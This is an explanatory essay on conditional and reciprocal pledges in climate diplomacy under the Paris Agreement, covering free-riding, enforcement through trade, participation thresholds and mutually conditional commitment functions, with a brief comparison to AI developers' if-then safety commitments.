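# Conditional and reciprocal pledges under pledge-and-review, in climate and AI agreements

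## Pledge-and-review and the parts of a conditional pledge

Pledge-and-review is a method of international agreement in which each party chooses its own commitment, reports on it, and renews it after a common review. The best-known example is the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, under which each country writes a climate plan called a nationally determined contribution (NDC). A country can make its pledge conditional by promising to do more if others act or pay, or by keeping the right to do less if they do not. Some AI companies and governments now make similar conditional promises about the safety of advanced AI systems.

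### From Kyoto's targets to national pledges

Climate diplomacy first relied on binding emission targets. Governments set them for industrialised countries in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which they added to the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). The targets averaged a 5 per cent cut from 1990 levels, and developing countries had none (Falkner 2016, *The Paris Agreement and the new logic of international climate politics*). The industrialised countries as a group met their targets, though Russia and other post-Soviet states did so mainly because their industry had collapsed. Canada missed its target and withdrew. Japan and Russia declined to take on new targets after 2012, and China's emissions, which Kyoto did not limit, grew fast.

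Keohane and Oppenheimer (2016), in *Paris*, put part of the blame on how Kyoto's targets were set. They argue that diplomats agreed on precise numbers with little input from domestic politics, and the United States then refused to ratify. But Patt, Rajamani and colleagues (2022), in *International cooperation*, a chapter of the UN climate panel's assessment report, credit Kyoto with avoiding substantial emissions, including in 20 countries whose emissions had fallen for a decade.

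At the 2009 Copenhagen conference, negotiators failed to produce a successor to the Kyoto Protocol, and a small group of leaders, including those of the United States, China and India, agreed on voluntary pledges instead. Falkner points out that large developing emitters now offered to contribute without waiting for rich countries to carry out all their earlier promises. In his reading, Kyoto had made the talks a fight over how to share the burden, and letting each country set its own target avoided that fight. Six years later, 195 countries adopted the same method in Paris.

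### What the Paris Agreement requires

Most of the binding duties in the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* concern procedure. Under Article 4, each party must prepare, communicate and maintain an NDC "that it intends to achieve". It must submit a new one every five years, and each is meant to go beyond the last. It must also pursue domestic measures with the aim of meeting its target. The article does not require it to succeed, so a country that makes a real effort but misses its target has not broken the treaty.

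A country that makes no real effort is in a weaker legal position. Rajamani's *Ambition and Differentiation in the 2015 Paris Agreement* describes the mitigation duties as binding obligations of conduct. The International Court of Justice addressed the same duties in its 2025 advisory opinion. United Nations University's *Delivering Climate Justice* interprets the opinion to mean that a state must act with due diligence and do more than write an NDC.

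Under Article 13, each party regularly submits an inventory of its emissions and the information needed to track progress towards its NDC. Experts review the submission to see whether the party is carrying out its plan, and other governments then discuss it. Every five years, starting in 2023, all parties hold the global stocktake under Article 14, which assesses their collective progress, including whether their plans together are enough, and informs the next round of pledges. No body rules on whether a single country's pledge is adequate, and Patt and colleagues note that critics of the agreement stress this gap.

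No body punishes countries under the Paris Agreement, either. Article 15 sets up a compliance committee that must work in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way. New NDCs with targets for 2035 were due in February 2025. Changemakr Asia's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026) reports that 45 countries had still not submitted one when the committee met in July 2026, and that twelve had ignored its repeated attempts to find out why. UA.News's *Paris Agreement Committee names three countries without NDCs* reports that the committee then named the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Senegal and North Korea in its annual report and invited them to a meeting in early 2027.

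Most parties to the agreement have nevertheless filed, though about 30 had not when the committee named the three. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from the COP31 climate conference in Antalya, put the number of parties with new NDCs at 167 by 18 November 2026. Governments never adopted the final version, which the EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) describes that version as lacking clear references to curbing fossil fuels or scaling up climate finance. Countries could keep filing pledges while the negotiations failed because they don't need anyone else's consent to file.

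### The free-rider problem

A simple example shows why countries that set their own pledges may cut emissions too little. Suppose there are ten identical countries, and each can make one cut. A cut costs the country that makes it 4 and gives every country, including that one, a benefit of 1. Each cut therefore yields a total benefit of 10 at a cost of 4, but the country that makes it loses 3.

| Number of other countries that cut | Payoff to a country that cuts | Payoff to a country that does not |
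|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 |

If all ten countries cut, each ends with 6, and if none does, each ends with 0. Yet in every row the country does better by 3 if it does not cut, because by cutting it would lose 4 and get back only 1 of the 10 units of benefit. If all ten governments reason correctly about their own interest, none will cut and each will end with 0.

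Economists call this free-riding. Keohane and Oppenheimer compare it to the prisoner's dilemma and doubt that reciprocity can easily enforce climate promises. Real countries vary more than the table shows. A very large emitter keeps a bigger share of the benefit from its own cuts. Cleaner air is a local benefit that other countries don't share, and Falkner reports that the cost of solar modules had fallen by about 10 per cent a year since 1980. A country whose own benefit exceeds its cost has no reason to wait for others. Scholars disagree about how much of climate policy still fits the table, and Patt and colleagues present the public-good view alongside others that treat the main task as speeding up a technological transition.

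Where the table does fit, a pledge that a country writes for itself changes none of the payoffs, but a condition might. Suppose four other countries have promised to cut if this one does, and will not cut otherwise. It gets 1 if it cuts (5 from the five cuts, minus its own cost of 4) and 0 if it doesn't, so it should cut, provided it believes the other four.

### What a conditional pledge consists of

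The Paris Agreement allows no reservations, so a country cannot attach conditions to the treaty itself. But it writes its own NDC, and nothing in Article 4 keeps conditions out of that. Take an invented pledge by one of the ten countries:

> We will cut emissions by 15 per cent by 2035. We will make that 25 per cent if, by the end of 2030, an independent panel finds that at least five of the other nine have passed laws requiring cuts of 15 per cent or more. If two of those five repeal their laws, we may return to 15 per cent.

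The 15 per cent is the unconditional part, which the country promises whatever others do. A government that hopes to bargain has some reason to set this number low, since it can't offer in exchange what it has already promised outright. But not all governments seem to be keeping it low. UNDP's *What third-generation NDCs mean for global climate action* finds that a growing proportion of countries have raised their unconditional targets.

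The other ten percentage points are the conditional part. In UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025), the secretariat projected that the 64 parties covered would emit the equivalent of about 13.0 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, or 12.3 billion if they also carried out every conditional element. A year later, with plans from 154 countries, the secretariat put the cut from 2019 levels at 6 per cent without the conditional targets and 9 per cent with them, as The Straits Times reported in *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026). Conditional targets thus account for about a third of the 9 per cent cut, which is still far below the 60 per cent that would give a reasonable chance of holding warming to 1.5°C.

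The trigger is the event or finding that makes the conditional part of a pledge fall due. Here it is a finding about five laws, which outsiders can check. They could not have checked the condition "if others do their fair share", because a country could pass on one yardstick for fairness and fail on another. Keohane and Oppenheimer list several, including total emissions, emissions per person, historical emissions and national wealth.

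The vaguer the condition, the more it matters who decides whether it has been met. The invented pledge names a panel to do this. The Paris Agreement has no equivalent. Its expert reviewers look at how a party carries out its own plan, and its compliance committee cannot declare that one country's action has made another country's promise fall due. Unless an NDC names somebody else, the country that made the promise decides whether it must now make the extra effort. This is awkward, because that country saves money if it finds that the others fell short.

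A pledge also needs a date for the trigger and a date for the extra action, with enough time between them to act. Official data arrive slowly. The UN's 2026 overview of countries' transparency reports covers progress in 2020 to 2022, according to WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026). With a similar delay, countries might not know until about 2034 whether a condition about actual emissions in 2030 had been met, one year before the extra cut was due. A condition about laws can be checked sooner, but passing a law doesn't show that a country has cut its emissions.

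The last part is the way out, meaning the circumstances in which the party may drop the extra effort after taking it on. The invented pledge limits these to two repeals. Article 4 of the Paris Agreement lets a party adjust its NDC at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition", but the agreement has no matching sentence about lowering one. Article 28 lets a party leave the treaty altogether, on a year's notice, once the agreement has been in force for it for three years. The United States has left twice.

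Governments could settle some of these points in common guidance on the features of NDCs. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) report in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* that governments discussed such guidance in Antalya but did not reach consensus. The item passes to the next session.

### Upward, downward and support conditions

An upward condition commits a party to do more if others act. The invented pledge has one, and so does the Paris Agreement, whose participation threshold kept it out of force until 55 parties with 55 per cent of world emissions had joined. A downward condition lets a party do less if others fail to act, as the clause about repealed laws does.

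A support condition makes the extra effort depend on finance, technology or training. Article 4 of the treaty gives it some footing, since it recognises that more support will allow developing countries to aim higher. In the ten-country case, a country that cuts alone is 3 worse off, so a payment of more than 3 makes the cut worth its while. The other nine gain 1 each from that cut. If each pays 0.4, the cutter receives 3.6 and everybody ends up 0.6 better off. (Each of the nine would of course prefer that the other eight paid, so free-riding returns in the matter of who funds the cut.)

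Upward and downward conditions can describe the same conduct. "I act if you act" and "I act unless you do not" both mean that I act when you do and not otherwise.

Governments rarely know all the facts in time, so the wording of a conditional pledge determines what a country must do without them. Under an upward condition, "I act if you act", the country need not act until someone shows that its partner has acted. Under a downward condition, "I act unless you do not", it must act from the start and needs evidence of its partner's failure before it may stop. Suppose the partner is one of the twelve governments that did not answer the compliance committee. With an upward condition, that silence would mean the country did not have to begin its extra effort. With a downward condition, the country would have to continue until somebody proved that the partner had done nothing. Two countries that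 each wait for proof of the other's action can also wait indefinitely, even though both would keep their pledges.

The downward form therefore protects the common effort better while information is poor. It is also riskier for the party that offers it, because that party acts first and may learn late that no one else acted.

### Conditions about capability

Some conditions do not concern what others do. The UNFCCC's *2023 NDC Synthesis Report* (2023) found that the conditional elements of NDCs depended mostly on finance, technology and training, but also on the availability of market mechanisms and on how much carbon forests and other ecosystems can absorb. Foreign governments cannot meet the last of these conditions by keeping their side of a bargain.

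AI developers make conditional pledges called "if-then commitments". These usually appear in a frontier safety policy, a developer's published rules on which safeguards its most capable models need. In a typical one, the developer promises that *if* tests show that a model could give serious help to someone building a biological weapon, *then* it will not release the model without stronger protections. The condition is a capability of the developer's own model, so rivals can neither trigger the promise nor cancel it. In the simplest arrangement, the developer also runs the tests.

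An if-then commitment has most of the parts described above, and the questions of who judges and how to exit matter just as much. But it contains no reciprocity. In terms of the ten-country case, a developer that keeps its promise bears the burden of the safeguards whether or not anyone else does, and a rival gains nothing extra by matching them. That changes if the developer adds that it may relax the safeguards when a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without them. This addition leaves the capability trigger unchanged but introduces a downward condition, which gives the least careful competitor some influence over whether the safeguards stay in place.

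## Keohane and Oppenheimer on reciprocity after Paris

A promise that depends on what others do is a form of reciprocity. In 2016, a few months after governments adopted the Paris Agreement, Keohane and Oppenheimer, a political scientist and a climate scientist at Princeton, asked how much reciprocity could help it. They expected governments to keep bargaining by exchanging promises, but to find it hard to punish each other for breaking them.

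### Agreements without an enforcer

Keohane and Oppenheimer start from the lack of a world government. The UN Security Council can order sanctions, as it did against Iraq in the 1990s, but it rarely does. Most agreements therefore have to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving or by staying in and cheating, even without outside punishment.

An agreement to drive on the right passes this test easily, because nobody wants to drive on the left once everyone else keeps to the right. Climate agreements do not, because countries can free-ride. Keohane and Oppenheimer argue that reciprocity usually has to supply the missing incentive in such cases.

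Keohane and Oppenheimer distinguish two uses of reciprocity. Negotiation reciprocity means exchanging promises, so that each party gets something for what it concedes. Enforcement reciprocity comes later and means withdrawing a benefit from a party that breaks its promise.

Under trade agreements, some domestic groups have a direct interest in punishing violations, and the punishment falls on the offender. If a country breaks the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), its partners can withdraw market access from it, and their exporters who have lost sales will press them to do so. Similarly, airlines avoid countries with unsafe airspace, and investors avoid governments that seize property.

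### Why punishment has to go through trade or money

Nobody can withhold a stable climate from just one country. In the ten-country case, a cut costs the country making it 4 and gives each of the ten countries 1, so each ends with 6 when all ten cut. If one country stops cutting, it gets 9 and the others get 5 each. If a second stops in protest, the first still gets 8, which is more than it had when it cooperated, while the eight countries still cutting drop to 4 each. The first country falls back to 6 only when three others have stopped, and by then the six still cutting get only 2 each.

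Each time a country retaliates, the cheat loses 1 and so does every loyal country. The retaliating country also saves the 4 its own cut would have cost, so outsiders would struggle to tell its punishment from ordinary free-riding.

Keohane and Oppenheimer conclude that enforcement must be indirect, through sanctions on trade or financial flows. Such sanctions can target a single country, but they also hurt importers and exporters in the imposing country and may spread the dispute to other issues. They cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, as a success. Governments could credibly threaten trade sanctions under that treaty because manufacturers quickly found cheap substitutes, few countries were likely to hold out, and monitoring cost little.

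Climate policy costs far more. The article cites an estimate that keeping warming below two degrees with high probability would reduce global consumption by 3 to 11 per cent by 2100. At that cost, a government takes a real risk if it acts and its partners don't.

Keohane and Oppenheimer also argue that the European Union could not credibly threaten to do less if others failed to perform, because it had already committed itself to large cuts and its voters supported them. On this view, an EU pledge to cut less if others fell short would have little influence on them. The EU could still offer to do more if others acted, as it did before Copenhagen when it offered to raise its cut from 20 to 30 per cent, but it had little to bargain with beyond those ten percentage points.

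### What the treaty text left open

Enforcement also requires that others can recognise a broken promise. Keohane and Oppenheimer found the treaty weak on this point too. They compare the phrase "with the aim of" in Article 4 to wording in the 1992 climate convention that had proved entirely ineffective.

Keohane and Oppenheimer were harsher about Article 13, on transparency, which they wrote "elevates vagueness to an art form". Its opening paragraphs stress flexibility. In places, developed countries "shall" provide information but developing countries "should". The article leaves the actual procedures to a later conference. Keohane and Oppenheimer expected that without real transparency, governments would renege unobserved and issue misleading statements about what they were doing.

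Later events have weakened the worry about Article 13 more than the one about Article 4. Governments adopted detailed reporting rules at Katowice in 2018, and the first reports under them were due at the end of 2024. A country that departs far from its plan now has more trouble hiding it for long.

Exposure may not change conduct. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes an experiment by the economist Scott Barrett and a colleague, in which players pledged chips towards a common goal. When players could review each other's pledges, they set higher goals and promised more, but they gave barely more than players without a review. The game left out voters and journalists, who might hold a real government to its word, but it suggests that embarrassment alone is a weak sanction.

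### What each group of countries can trade

With direct punishment ruled out, states must rely mainly on negotiation reciprocity. Keohane and Oppenheimer simplify the bargaining to three groups: the rich countries of the OECD, the large emerging economies (Brazil, Russia, India and China), and small, poor states.

| Group | What it can offer or withhold | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Rich OECD countries | Cuts in their own emissions, money, technical help | Tight limits on emissions in the emerging economies |
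| Large emerging economies | Limits on their very large emissions | Growth, flexibility, market access, sometimes money and technology |
| Small, poor states | Their consent, and an appeal to fairness | Light duties and money for adaptation |

The bargain between rich and emerging economies matters most, because most emissions are at stake there. Rich countries need emerging ones to stop increasing their emissions within ten or fifteen years, and in return can offer finance, technical help and deeper cuts of their own.

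Rich countries can more easily reach a bargain with small, poor states, because they need those states' consent more than their emissions cuts. Keohane and Oppenheimer thought both sides would probably be satisfied if the poor states accepted lax reporting duties in exchange for adaptation money.

Such deals can settle at two levels. In the high-level outcome, emerging economies make substantial cuts, and rich countries bear real costs to bring that about. In the low-level outcome, poor countries and some emerging ones only pretend to fight climate change, and rich countries only pretend to pay them for it. Little changes, but the agreement protects everyone's reputation.

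The low-level outcome is hard to recognise from the outside, because governments still hold conferences and publish plans. Seidel (2026), in *The “collective therapy session” at UNFCCC COP30*, makes a related charge, treating the 2025 finance talks in Belém as a performance that let governments avoid the question of climate debt. A conditional pledge can fit either outcome, because "We will do more if you pay" is a serious offer only when payment is likely.

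### Why the decision lies in domestic politics

Keohane and Oppenheimer do not think the text of the Paris Agreement determines which outcome the world gets. They describe climate diplomacy as a "two-level game", political scientist Robert Putnam's term for a situation in which a government must bargain abroad while keeping a coalition together at home. A finance minister may agree that it makes sense to pay for cheaper emissions cuts in India but lack the votes to do it.

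Keohane and Oppenheimer list five reasons a government might have for acting on climate change. It may want cleaner air or a different energy system anyway, or its voters may demand action. It may hope for diplomatic goodwill from larger powers, or for a good international reputation that it can use at home. Finally, it may want other states to cut their emissions in return, which is the only one of the five that is reciprocity in the strict sense.

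Keohane and Oppenheimer therefore put much of their hope in organised groups inside countries. Human rights treaties offer a precedent. They are unenforceable and often broken, yet local campaigners can use them to shame their own governments. Climate campaigners face a harder task because they must also persuade their supporters to pay. Keohane and Oppenheimer still say that committed countries may have to punish those that renege, though they don't think it will be easy.

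### Collective and club reciprocity

In a 1986 article, Keohane had distinguished specific reciprocity, in which parties exchange things of clearly equal value in a strict order, from diffuse reciprocity, in which they expect only rough balance over time. Houskeeper (2025), in *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties*, describes Kyoto, with its jointly negotiated targets, as specific reciprocity and Paris, with its rounds of pledges, as diffuse. A pledge with a precise trigger, such as five laws by 2030, would bring some specific reciprocity back into the Paris system.

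Houskeeper, a political scientist at Princeton, then distinguishes two kinds of reciprocity by who suffers from the punishment. Under *collective reciprocity*, the only penalty for cheating is that the treaty may fail for everyone. *Club reciprocity* penalises only the offender, by denying it a benefit of membership such as market access.

Collective reciprocity can work in a small group, where each member knows that its own defection might end the whole effort. In a larger group, each member matters less, so that threat is weaker. Costly duties also make cheating more tempting. Houskeeper argues that climate treaties face both problems because they do little good unless many countries make expensive cuts. In the ten-country case, if the other nine carried out a promise to stop when one stops, the cheat's payoff would fall from 6 to 0. But each of the nine would also lose 5, so the cheat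 may well doubt that they would do it.

To test this, Houskeeper compares countries in each treaty with a weighted mix of other countries whose earlier emissions followed a similar path. Kyoto at first appears to have lowered members' emissions by about 25 per cent of their 1990 level. The effect disappears once the comparison accounts for income and democracy, which also predict which countries took on targets.

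Because every party to Paris has a pledge, Houskeeper compares 40 countries with stringent targets to countries with weaker ones, from 2016 to 2022. He counts a target as stringent only if it is unconditional and absolute and covers nearly all greenhouse gases. The estimated effects of stringent targets are close to zero. But he finds an effect for the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), powerful greenhouse gases used in cooling. Countries with strict Kigali duties emitted less HFC than the comparison group, by about 12 per cent of their 1990 level. Houskeeper attributes this to club reciprocity in the Montreal system, which combines trade restrictions for outsiders with money for members that comply.

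The Paris result is only limited evidence that the agreement failed to cut emissions. Both groups belong to the treaty, so the method would miss any effect that Paris had on all of them, and the margin of error allows for a cut of up to about 8 per cent of 1990 emissions. The test also stops in 2022, well before the 2030 deadline that most of the first pledges set.

The Kigali result fits Houskeeper's theory, but the trade penalty may not have produced it. The amendment's ban on trading HFCs with non-members does not start until 2033, so between 2019 and 2022 it could only have worked as a distant threat. Many of the countries with strict duties were also EU members, and the EU had been phasing down HFCs under its own law since 2015.

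### The objection that free-riding is the wrong problem

All of this assumes that governments hold back because they fear that others will free-ride on their efforts. Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, deny that this fear is the main driver of climate policy. They reviewed statistics, archives and interviews with policymakers, and found little support for the free-rider model given how influential it is. In their view, the main conflict is distributive, between those within a country who would gain from climate policy and those who would lose. For example, a coal company opposes a carbon tax whatever other governments do, and a maker of wind turbines supports one.

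If they are right, conditional pledges address a worry that few governments have. A promise by China to cut emissions further, for example, would not win over a German car worker who expects to lose his job.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, disputed this argument. As they summarise it, Aklin and Mildenberger hold that the free-rider model implies both that countries should match each other's policies and that they should do nothing without a treaty to restrain free-riding.

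The ten-country case shows why the first test is poor. A pure free-rider there never cuts emissions, whatever other countries do. Governments that ignore each other's policies could therefore be free-riding or thinking only of domestic interests. The second test is better, since countries did adopt climate policies without a treaty that solved the problem. But some countries gain from acting alone, even if free-riding deters the rest.

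Aklin and Mildenberger (2023), in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, stood by their position. They are closer to Keohane and Oppenheimer than the titles suggest, because both pairs look to domestic politics to explain what governments decide. They disagree about whether a government with domestic support for acting would still hold back for fear that other countries would free-ride.

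### What other countries did when the United States left

The United States provided a rough natural test. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the country would leave the Paris Agreement, and the exit took effect in November 2020. The country rejoined under President Biden three months later. Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025, which took effect a year later, and in January 2026 he also ordered the country out of the underlying climate convention.

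If countries enforced climate promises directly, some should have responded to broken promises by cutting their own emissions less. Keohane and Oppenheimer's argument gives little reason to expect that response, though it allows for other countries offering less in later rounds of bargaining.

No other country followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement after 2017. The other members of the G20 declared the agreement irreversible that July. Turkey came closest to a reciprocal response, when President Erdoğan said that the American decision made his parliament less likely to ratify. But he also complained about Turkey's access to climate finance, and Turkey ratified in 2021.

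Countries then revised their pledges in different directions:

- **Raised while the US was leaving.** In September 2020 the European Commission proposed to raise the EU's 2030 target from 40 to 55 per cent below 1990 levels, and member states agreed in December. China announced in the same month as the Commission that it would aim for carbon neutrality before 2060.
- **Kept or weakened.** Australia kept its target of 26 to 28 per cent. Brazil kept its 43 per cent on paper but measured it from a higher estimate of its 2005 emissions, which allowed it to emit more.
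- **Raised after the US returned.** Japan had restated its old target of 26 per cent in March 2020. It moved to 46 per cent in April 2021, at a summit where Biden promised to halve American emissions. Canada raised its target at the same meeting.

Japan and Canada look like cases of negotiation reciprocity, since they raised their 2030 targets when the United States had something to offer again. But both had adopted net-zero goals in 2020 and would probably have had to raise those targets anyway.

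After the second withdrawal, the EU, China, Japan, Canada and Australia put forward 2035 targets that went beyond their 2030 ones. China's target, a cut of 7 to 10 per cent from peak emissions, was its first for an absolute reduction in all greenhouse gases. These targets are weaker evidence of resolve than they seem, because a target for a later year ought to be higher anyway.

Some governments relaxed their domestic climate policies. Canada ended its consumer carbon charge in 2025, and the EU decided to let foreign carbon credits cover up to five percentage points of its 90 per cent emissions reduction target for 2040. The arguments in both places were largely about costs to households and industry, as Aklin and Mildenberger would predict.

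The U.S. withdrawals did not set off a collapse, and no government openly cut its target to punish the United States. This is consistent with Keohane and Oppenheimer, but it would also be true if governments had never paid much attention to each other. We also can't observe what China would have pledged in 2025 if the United States had still been in the treaty. Rowan's *From Gridlock to Ratchet* looks for statistical evidence that countries with close trade or political ties influence each other's pledges.

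### Border charges as enforcement

No country imposed trade sanctions on the United States for leaving the Paris Agreement. The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism is the closest thing to the indirect enforcement that Keohane and Oppenheimer had in mind. It covers imports of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Houskeeper, writing before it took full effect, saw such carbon tariffs as a possible basis for club reciprocity.

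Roughly, the charge requires an importer to report the emissions from making the goods and buy certificates to cover those emissions, at the price European producers pay for permits. The importer can deduct any carbon price the foreign producer has already paid. If a tonne of steel caused two tonnes of emissions, the European price was €75 per tonne of emissions and the producer had paid €20 per tonne at home, the full charge would be €110.

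This formula does not include a country's pledge. A producer pays the same whether its government has met its NDC, missed it or left the Paris Agreement. A country that meets its pledge by subsidising solar power rather than pricing carbon gets no deduction. An American steelmaker with low emissions pays little, although its government has left the agreement. The EU designed the charge to stop production from moving to places with weaker climate rules, not to punish broken pledges.

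The EU's border charge may still change what other governments do. A government whose exporters face the charge can introduce a carbon price and keep the revenue that would otherwise go to Europe. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel and cement to the EU, passed a law in July 2025 to set up an emissions trading system, partly because of the border charge. The incentive is real, but it is only an incentive to price carbon in a few industries.

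By late 2026 there was also little experience to judge by. The charge has applied to imports since January 2026, but importers cannot buy the certificates until February 2027. It starts well below its full level because European producers will still receive some free permits until 2034. The United Kingdom plans a similar charge from 2027.

Houskeeper warns that domestic industries may co-opt such tariffs to protect themselves, and that poor countries may have to adopt policies they cannot afford or lose important markets. Keohane and Oppenheimer worried about the harm to the country that imposes the penalty, a problem the EU has already faced. The United States began withdrawing from the Paris Agreement in January 2025. That August, under pressure from American tariffs on its exports, the EU promised Washington to work on more flexibility in how the border charge applies.

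## How linked pledges can support cooperation, and when they fail

Governments that cannot easily punish each other through trade can instead link their pledges, so that one country's refusal releases the others from theirs. This can remove the reason to free-ride, but it also lets any one country make the whole agreement collapse.

### Participation thresholds

The simplest link is a participation threshold, under which no pledge binds until enough countries have signed. Suppose that in the ten-country case, where a cut costs 4 and gives every country 1, the pledges bind only if all ten sign. If the other nine have signed, a country gets 6 by signing and 0 by refusing, because its refusal cancels every cut. If another country has already refused, signing has no effect. So no country can lose by signing, whereas without the threshold it lost 3 by cutting.

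However, a single refusal leaves everyone at 0, and a government may refuse for reasons outside the payoffs, such as a hostile parliament. If each of the ten has a 90 per cent chance of getting the treaty approved at home, independently of the others, the chance that all ten succeed is only 35 per cent, while the chance that at least eight do is 93 per cent.

That is a reason to lower the threshold, but a lower threshold allows free-riding again. If five signatures are enough, exactly five countries sign. Each signer gets 1 and would get 0 by pulling out, because the other four pledges would lapse. Each outsider gets 5 and would get only 2 by joining.

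| Signatures needed | Countries that cut | Payoff to a signer | Payoff to an outsider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6 | – | 60 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 48 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 30 |

With a threshold of eight or five, every country would rather stay out. They may all hold back in the hope that enough others will join, and then none of them cuts emissions.

The all-ten threshold can also fail because countries can renegotiate. If nine countries sign and one refuses, the treaty requires no cuts. But the nine could write a new treaty without the holdout and get 5 each instead of 0, while the holdout would get 9. If it expects them to do this, it should refuse. Economists' models of climate treaties differ on what happens after a defection. In Chander and Tulkens's approach, as *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) describes it, any defection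 makes the whole coalition dissolve, so nobody gains by defecting. Other models allow smaller coalitions to form.

Larger groups in laboratory experiments have more trouble setting up institutions that support cooperation. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) let players create institutions that could punish free-riders or enforce commitments. Such institutions had helped small groups cooperate in earlier experiments, but they almost never formed when groups grew from four people to eight or twelve. A larger group is more likely to include someone who disagrees, and Detemple and Kosfeld note that this matters most when unanimity is required.

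### The National Popular Vote Compact

American states have had a threshold pledge of this kind since 2006. A presidential candidate needs 270 of the 538 electoral votes to win, and most states give theirs to whoever wins the state. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, a state passes a law promising its electoral votes to the winner of the nationwide vote, but the law takes effect only once the member states together hold at least 270.

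A state that joins early therefore risks very little. Colorado, for example, doesn't have to give its electoral votes to a candidate its voters rejected while other states still follow their own voters. Virginia joined in April 2026, bringing the compact to 18 states and the District of Columbia, with 222 votes (NPR, *Virginia joins a national effort*, 2026). After the November 2026 elections, Democrats will control the governments of five more states with a combined 61 votes, enough to pass the threshold if all five join. The Week's *Democrats’ electoral sweep opens a path to end the Electoral College* adds that no Republican-led state has joined and that court challenges are likely.

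The compact shows that separate legislatures can write matching conditional laws and leave them in place for years. Such laws can take a long time to have any effect, and after twenty years the compact has not yet affected an election. Its designers also had an easier problem than climate negotiators do. Once the members hold 270 electoral votes, the popular-vote winner becomes president whatever the other states do, whereas a climate agreement among five of ten countries would still lack the cuts that the other five don't make.

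### Conditional commitment functions

Under a threshold, each party can only sign or not sign. Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, has worked out a version in which parties can offer different amounts on different conditions. *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* (Heitzig 2025) analyses a mechanism in which each party submits a conditional commitment function, a rule that sets the minimum the party commits to do for every level of action by others. This minimum can rise in steps or gradually, but it must never fall when others do more.

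Party i takes action aᵢ, the other parties take actions a₋ᵢ, and party i's rule is cᵢ. A set of actions is feasible if aᵢ ≤ cᵢ(a₋ᵢ) for every party, so that no party has to do more than it offered in response to the others' actions. Usually several sets are feasible, and the set in which no party acts always is. The largest feasible set, a*, becomes binding, and each party must then do at least its share.

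With step-shaped rules, anyone can find a* by hand, starting with every party's highest offer and checking each party's condition. If a condition fails, that party's action drops to the most its rule still allows, and every condition is checked again. When a check changes nothing, the remaining actions are a*.

If two countries each say "I will cut if you cut", they keep their word whether both cut or neither does, so each can end up waiting for the other. Heitzig's mechanism avoids this standoff by taking the largest set, which means both must cut.

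The offers can cover different issues. Heitzig illustrates this with the package that G7 leaders agreed in Bonn in 1978 after long preparation. In his reconstruction, the United States would reduce its oil imports if France cut tariffs, and France would cut tariffs if Germany pursued faster growth. Germany's promise depended on British tariffs, Britain's on Japanese policy, Japan's on Canadian growth, and Canada's on the United States again. No country had a reason to act first, but all six could act together. If one had backed out, only the two unconditional promises would have survived, an American one on inflation and a Japanese one on the trade surplus.

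### A four-country example

In climate policy, parliaments could do this without a treaty. Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023), in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, propose that each country pass a law that contains its rule and commits it to the largest set of actions that all such laws allow. They give an example with four countries, in billions of tonnes of carbon (GtC) a year:

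- **Country A** will cut 1 GtC for every 2 GtC of cuts worldwide, up to a maximum of 10.
- **Countries B, C and D** will each cut 8 GtC if the world total is at least 30.

Their highest offers are 10, 8, 8 and 8, which add up to 34. That is above 30, so the conditions of B, C and D hold. Half of 34 is 17, so A has to make its maximum cut of 10. Every condition holds, and the four cuts become binding as soon as the last parliament passes its law. (The tonnages are purely illustrative, since 34 GtC is about three times what the world emits from fossil fuels in a year.)

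If D repeals its law, the highest offers of the other three add up to only 26 GtC. That is below 30, so B and C no longer have to cut anything. A promised to make half of the total cuts, but it can't make just half if it is the only country cutting, so its obligation also falls to zero. The three countries were willing to cut 26 GtC between them, yet none of them is now legally required to cut anything. The same would happen if A dropped out instead, because the others could reach only 24.

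B and C could protect themselves with a second, lower offer, such as cutting 5 GtC each if the world total is at least 15. If D left, A would then cut 10 and B and C 5 each, for a total of 20. But this fallback also makes leaving more attractive to D, which could stop cutting and still benefit from those 20 GtC of cuts, when it would otherwise lose all of the others' cuts. Parties that write such rules therefore face the same choice as with thresholds, between an agreement that one refusal can destroy and one that leaves some room to free-ride.

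Another reason Heitzig and colleagues prefer smooth rules to steps is that if a country goes into recession and lowers its offer, the other countries' obligations adjust automatically, so no other parliament has to amend its law. They concede that countries which already act unconditionally may be at a disadvantage because they have less left to offer. Keohane and Oppenheimer saw the EU in a similar position.

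### What the theory proves

A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. Conditional commitment functions do not guarantee cooperation under this definition. Heitzig proves that any outcome can be an equilibrium as long as every party does at least as well as it would without a deal, and this includes having no deal. If nine countries submit a rule committing them to do nothing, the tenth cannot bring about a deal by submitting a generous one.

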